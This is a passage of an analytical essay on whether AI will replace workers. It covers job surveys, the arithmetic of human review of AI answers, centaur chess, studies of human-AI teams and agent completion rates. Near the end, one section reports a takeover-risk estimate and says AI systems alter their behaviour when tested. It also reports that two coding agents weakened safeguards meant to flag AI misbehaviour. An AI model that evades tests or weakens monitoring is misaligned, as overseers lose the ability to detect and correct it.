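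This result and the Stanford one can both be true. A graduate who wanted to write software and ended up waiting tables counts as employed in the survey but isn't on a software company's payroll. Fairlie and Wu also compared 2026 with the four years before it, so any harm AI did gradually in 2024 and 2025 is part of their baseline.

There is little evidence that AI has harmed the workforce as a whole. According to SIEPR, unemployment rose by 0.77 percentage points between 2022 and 2026 among workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, and by 0.85 points among those in the least exposed. Only 5% of firms in a Census Bureau survey reported any effect of AI on employment, and as many reported gains as losses. Another study found that firms grew by 10% in the two years after adopting AI, but companies that expect to grow are probably more likely to buy it. *The Economist* estimated that AI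 had created a million American jobs, according to Semafor's *AI is not yet driving US job losses* (2026). Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* (2026), a review of the research, calls the evidence inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups premature.

So far, the forecast that AI will replace few people has held up for the economy as a whole, but it looks doubtful for people at the start of their careers.

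### Why there have been no mass layoffs

Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu argue in their 2026 book *Messy Jobs* that most jobs are bundles of tasks that one person has to do together. A radiologist reads scans, but also checks them against the patient's history, judges how urgent they are and signs the report. If AI reads the scans, the radiologist still has to do the other tasks. This could protect jobs for a long time, though the protection weakens as AI takes over more of the bundle.

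Slow adoption, by contrast, only postpones the effect. The Census Bureau estimates that about 20% of American firms use AI. Even those firms mostly use it narrowly, either for one or two functions or only occasionally across a wider range of tasks. Companies bought personal computers heavily in the 1980s, but the economic returns became clear only in the late 1990s, after they had retrained staff and reorganized their work. Joseph Fuller of Harvard Business School likewise thinks clumsy implementation is much of what prevents large-scale disruption, according to *Why AI hasn’t triggered mass layoffs — yet* (Boles, 2026). If he is right, the lack of disruption so far is due as much to bad management as to any lasting need for people.

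Doug Elmendorf, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, told Boles that AI's effect on jobs so far has "very little predictive power" for the next five to fifteen years. He thinks significant job losses are very likely over the next couple of decades, but he expects most of the people affected to find new work. In one scenario he described with two co-authors, AI keeps about 3 million Americans, or 2% of the labor force, out of work at any given time.

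Thomas Davenport, a professor at Babson College, co-wrote *Only Humans Need Apply*, which argued that people and AI augmenting each other was by far the most likely outcome and the smartest. "That was right for about a decade," he says in Babson Thought & Action's *AI, Jobs, and Uncertainty* (2026), but he now says that anyone who isn't worried about AI and the labor market is "not paying attention."

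Davenport changed his mind because the technology changed. Earlier AI mostly helped people make decisions, such as what price to charge, and it replaced few jobs. Generative AI and AI agents produce content and perform tasks, which brings them much closer to doing the job itself. But Davenport also warns that past forecasts of job losses were "horribly wrong, and mostly too pessimistic about job loss." He says not much has happened so far, though he thinks some losses are likely.

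Davenport's research found that only 2% of companies announcing AI-related job cuts had the technology in place to do the work. The others were mostly acting on what they expected AI to do later. AI skills offer little protection against these cuts, because the decision doesn't depend on how well anyone uses the tools. Davenport worries most about entry-level workers, since companies that stop hiring them will eventually run short of experienced ones. He says nobody has worked out what to do about it.

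## Whether people still add value as AI becomes more capable

The demand calculation was based on the assumption that every unit of work still needs some human labor. Lakhani's claim depends on the same assumption, because humans with AI can replace humans without AI only where employers still want a human. For an employer who could use AI alone, the value a person adds is the value of what the person and the AI produce together, minus the value of what the AI would produce by itself. Keeping the person is worthwhile only if that difference is greater than the person's wages plus any losses from the delay they add.

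A worker can outperform every non-user and still fail this test, since it compares the worker with the software rather than with colleagues.

### When a reviewer stops helping

A reviewer who improves a weaker AI's accuracy can reduce a stronger AI's accuracy, even if the reviewer works just as well. Suppose an AI system answers customers' insurance questions and a person reviews each answer before it goes out, correcting 50% of the AI's errors but spoiling 5% of its correct answers. If the AI gets 80 of 100 answers right, the reviewer fixes 10 of the 20 errors and spoils 4 of the 80 correct answers, so accuracy rises to 86%. If the AI gets 95 right, the reviewer fixes 2.5 errors on average and spoils 4.75 correct answers, so accuracy falls to 92.75%.

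If a reviewer corrects half of an AI's errors and spoils 5% of its correct answers, an AI accuracy of a becomes 0.95a + 0.5(1 − a) after review. Review therefore improves accuracy only when a is below 0.5 / 0.55, or about 91%. In general, a reviewer who corrects a share c of the errors and spoils a share s of the correct answers helps only when the AI's accuracy is below c / (c + s). If the reviewer still corrects half of the errors but spoils only 1% of the correct answers, that threshold rises to about 98%, so knowing when to leave an answer alone matters a great deal.

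Human review becomes too expensive before the break-even point, where it stops adding correct answers. Suppose reviewing 100 answers costs $300. When the AI is 80% accurate, review yields six more correct answers, at $50 each. At 90%, it yields only half a correct answer more on average, at $600 per extra correct answer. Some employers would pay $600 to avoid a wrong diagnosis, but few would to avoid a clumsy email.

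The example also keeps the reviewer's two rates fixed as AI improves. If the errors that remain are the hardest to spot, the reviewer will catch a smaller share of them and the break-even point will come sooner.

### Why different errors matter

Langlotz gave Knowable Magazine a hypothetical example in which an AI tool finds 95% of the lung nodules on chest scans, while radiologists find 90%. He argues against replacing the radiologists, because human and machine intelligence are different in kind, so a radiologist will find some of the 5% that the tool misses.

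A radiologist's value when working with an AI tool depends on how many of the tool's missed nodules they find. Out of 1,000 nodules, the tool misses 50 and the radiologist misses 100. If the misses are unrelated, the radiologist finds 45 of the tool's 50, and together they catch 995. If those 50 are too faint for the radiologist to see as well, the radiologist adds nothing. A second AI tool that finds 94% of the nodules is more accurate than the radiologist overall, but if it also misses 45 of those 50, it adds only five.

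This calculation leaves out false alarms. A hospital that accepts every nodule reported by either the radiologist or the AI also accepts every false alarm, so somebody has to judge which is right when they disagree. Nina Kottler, the chief medical AI officer of Mosaic Clinical Technologies, told the magazine that this isn't easy. She talks to any radiologist who accepts a 95% accurate tool's results 99 times out of 100, since that radiologist can have caught at most one of the tool's five errors. One study of mammograms found that even experienced radiologists became much less accurate when the AI gave them a wrong prediction.

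Kottler wants doctors to learn where a particular tool fails, for example that it gets 30% of scans wrong if the patient moved. This training is more specific than a general course in using AI. In a 2026 survey by the American Medical Association, more than a quarter of physicians said they had received no AI training.

### Chess teams

Chess has an unusually long record of people working with machines that play better than they do. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. A year later, Kasparov held the first game of "centaur" chess, in which a person and a computer play as a team (Case, *How To Become A Centaur*, 2018).

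Centaurs became famous through a 2005 online tournament open to any mix of people and computers. Several groups of strong grandmasters entered with several computers each, but two American amateurs with three computers won. In his 2010 New York Review of Books essay, *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov credited their skill at directing the machines to look deeply into positions. He concluded that weak players with a better process could beat both a strong computer alone and strong players with a worse process. Case's explanation is that grandmasters were good at long-term strategy and computers at calculating millions of moves, so each covered the other's weakness.

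The teams' advantage may have been smaller than this suggests. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, used a newer chess program to judge play in eight such events from 2005 to 2008. His *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* reports that teams chose the program's preferred move more often than computers alone did, taking 42 of the top 50 places on that measure. But the teams did slightly worse on the average size of their errors. Many of the computers that beat them on this second measure had more time to compute, so the comparison is a little unfair to the teams.

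The advantage lasted longest in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and the rules allow computers. In 2017 Jon Edwards beat the reigning Russian correspondence champion with a prepared move that people and machines had overlooked because it appears to lose a piece. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, says such wins were still possible two years earlier, before neural-network programs became so strong. Now strong events regularly end without a win. Edwards won the world championship with a score of plus two, and one of his wins came from an opponent's clerical error. He expects accountants, doctors and lawyers to come under similar stress within a decade.

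That forecast goes well beyond his evidence. Chess has a ceiling, since nobody can beat perfect play, and players with the same excellent software draw with each other. A marketing plan or a medical treatment can nearly always get better, but a person stops adding value once they can no longer find the errors that remain.

The independent writer Gwern Branwen argued in the comments on Aaronson's *We Are the God of the Gaps (a little poem)* that a person with a chess program cannot always match it by copying its moves, because players have lost games by clicking on the wrong square. Someone who only copies moves would expect a wage while correcting none of the program's mistakes and occasionally adding new ones.

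Gwern had earlier accused Kasparov and the economist Tyler Cowen, who used centaurs as a model for future work in his book *Average Is Over*, of being "very irresponsible" and fostering complacency. In a comment that avturchin (2018) reposted in *Gwern about centaurs*, he wrote that it should have been obvious that chess programs would keep improving until the human became a liability. He estimated that the centaur era lasted barely a decade in chess and at most a year in Go. His criticism came five years before Lakhani's interview, but it applies to anyone who treats a temporary partnership as permanent.

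"Barely a decade" is probably too short, since Edwards was still finding moves the machines had missed nearly twenty years after the first centaur game. But even twenty years is only half a career. A commenter objected that nobody can generalize from games with fixed rules and full information to all human work. Gwern replied that Cowen and Kasparov shouldn't have generalized from chess either, when they liked the conclusion. That is a fair answer to them, but Gwern thereby concedes that we can't use chess to predict how long partnerships in other work will last.

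### Experiments on people working with AI

The broadest evidence from other work is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour*. It pools 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together.

People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations on average, which supports Lakhani's comparison between users and non-users. But they did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations. This undermines the assumption that a person using AI also outperforms AI alone.

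The averages hide a large split. Where people were better than AI to begin with, adding AI produced a gain of 0.46 over people alone. Where AI was better, adding a person produced a loss of 0.54 compared with AI alone. The paper illustrates this with one experiment that used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
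| Classifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. If so, experts will keep their value longer than novices.

When the task was to choose between fixed options, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. They did slightly better when the task was to create something, such as a text or an image, but that gain was small enough to be due to chance, and only about a tenth of the results came from such tasks. Most of the experiments also had a person make every final decision. Only three divided the work between the person and the AI in advance, as a sensible employer might.

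These results are now mostly of historical interest because the experiments took place before generative AI was widely used at work, and both the tools and people's experience with them have since changed.

A 2025 study of medical diagnosis is more encouraging. It used over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 written cases. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, groups that combined people and AI were more accurate than people alone or AI alone, because their different errors canceled out. This result supports Langlotz's argument, but it is evidence for pooling several opinions, which is different from asking one doctor to check an AI's answer. A hospital that needs several doctors for each case will also find the extra accuracy expensive.

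### Agents that work unaided

In most of these experiments, the AI answered a single question and a person decided what to do with the answer. AI agents now carry out longer tasks by themselves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often the company's agents finish the research tasks its staff give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46% without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March.

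OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so better agents may explain only part of the rise. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, and presumably keep many that agents would fail, so the 46% doesn't mean agents can do nearly half of a researcher's job.

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a survey of how much researchers value AI agents. The median respondent of 101 would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. The trade was hypothetical. The colleagues they would give up also use agents, so the result is much closer to Lakhani's caveat about needing fewer people than to his claim that people with AI will replace people without it.

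Claude led 26% of AI research and development work at Anthropic in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad instruction, under human supervision, and the figure relies partly on Claude's own ratings. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, which covers earlier figures from OpenAI, describes people still deciding what needs doing while several agents work on limited pieces of it. That arrangement fits Lakhani's claim well, as long as deciding what to do takes many people.

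### AI as a tool in human hands

Lakhani treats AI here as a tool that a person has, much as Baldwin did when comparing it to a power drill. Critics of this view make separate arguments about economics and safety.

The economic argument is that agents will do the whole job, leaving nothing for a human with AI to do. The historian Yuval Noah Harari made an early version of it, which Collins (2018) quotes in *A New Useless Class?*. He thought human-AI teams in medicine, policing and banking might lose their advantage over AI alone, as chess teams did. He added that a company can update every copy of an AI doctor at once about a new disease, which is impossible with human doctors. Tests of individual skill can't measure this advantage, so it might make sense to replace all the humans in a line of work even if some of them are still better than the machine.

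Collins, who writes about behavioral economics, adds that computers played chess better than most people for decades before Kasparov lost to one. Only the best players could improve on a computer's play by partnering with it, so most people never had that option. Many workers whose employers now urge them to partner with AI may also be unable to improve on its work.

Neither writer was answering Lakhani, but the economic argument directly challenges his claim. If agents can do a job alone for less than a person with AI costs, AI replaces humans in that job, even those who know how to use it. The figures from OpenAI and Anthropic show movement in that direction in a field unusually well suited to agents, but they don't show that AI has replaced humans even there.

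The safety argument is that highly capable AI systems may act against their developers' intentions. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, made this argument at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years." By takeover he means that AI systems pursuing goals make the decisions and people can no longer stop them. He puts the risk for next year alone at about 10%, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026).

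These numbers are one expert's judgment, but some evidence supports the concern behind them. Christiano said that AI systems can already recognize when somebody is testing them and adjust their behavior, as Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*. In October, OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

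Lakhani's claim is about which people employers will want, while Christiano's safety warning is about whether people will stay in control of AI. These are separate questions, because AI could take every job and remain obedient, or become dangerous while nearly everyone still had work. Christiano's warning is therefore no reason to think Lakhani was wrong about workers, and evidence that AI users do better work doesn't rebut that warning.

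### Reasons to keep people in the work

One reply to the economic argument is that somebody has to be accountable. Vaccaro and colleagues note that full automation is sometimes impossible for legal, ethical or safety reasons. In those cases the employer must choose between a person with AI and a person without it, which is the comparison Lakhani had in mind. But accountability may not require many people. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it and tested the repair, then asked an engineer whether to put it into use. One engineer can approve many repairs in a day, though perhaps without reviewing each one carefully.

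Another reply is that people have better judgment about what is worth doing. That is a good reason to keep people today, but researchers at OpenAI, who are well placed to know, aren't sure how long people will keep this advantage. They criticized their agents' research judgment, complained about "AI slop" and said the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from humans. They also said OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and one researcher had "no confidence" that their own advantage in ideas would last.

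Customers may also prefer a person. Chess is the best example, because people kept playing and watching human games long after a cheap program could beat most grandmasters. But in chess this preference counts against Lakhani's claim. The audience wants unaided humans, and chess sites normally use software to catch players who get help from a computer, so a human with AI can't replace a human without it. Patients who want to talk to a doctor, however, probably don't mind if the doctor uses AI. It is much harder to say how many jobs depend on such preferences, and how much extra people will pay for a human.

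Finally, AI is still unreliable at many tasks. OpenAI estimates that its agents succeed 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. This unreliability leaves plenty of work for people, but workers can't count on AI remaining bad at any particular task. The agents' success rate on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours rose from 13% in March to 35% in October.
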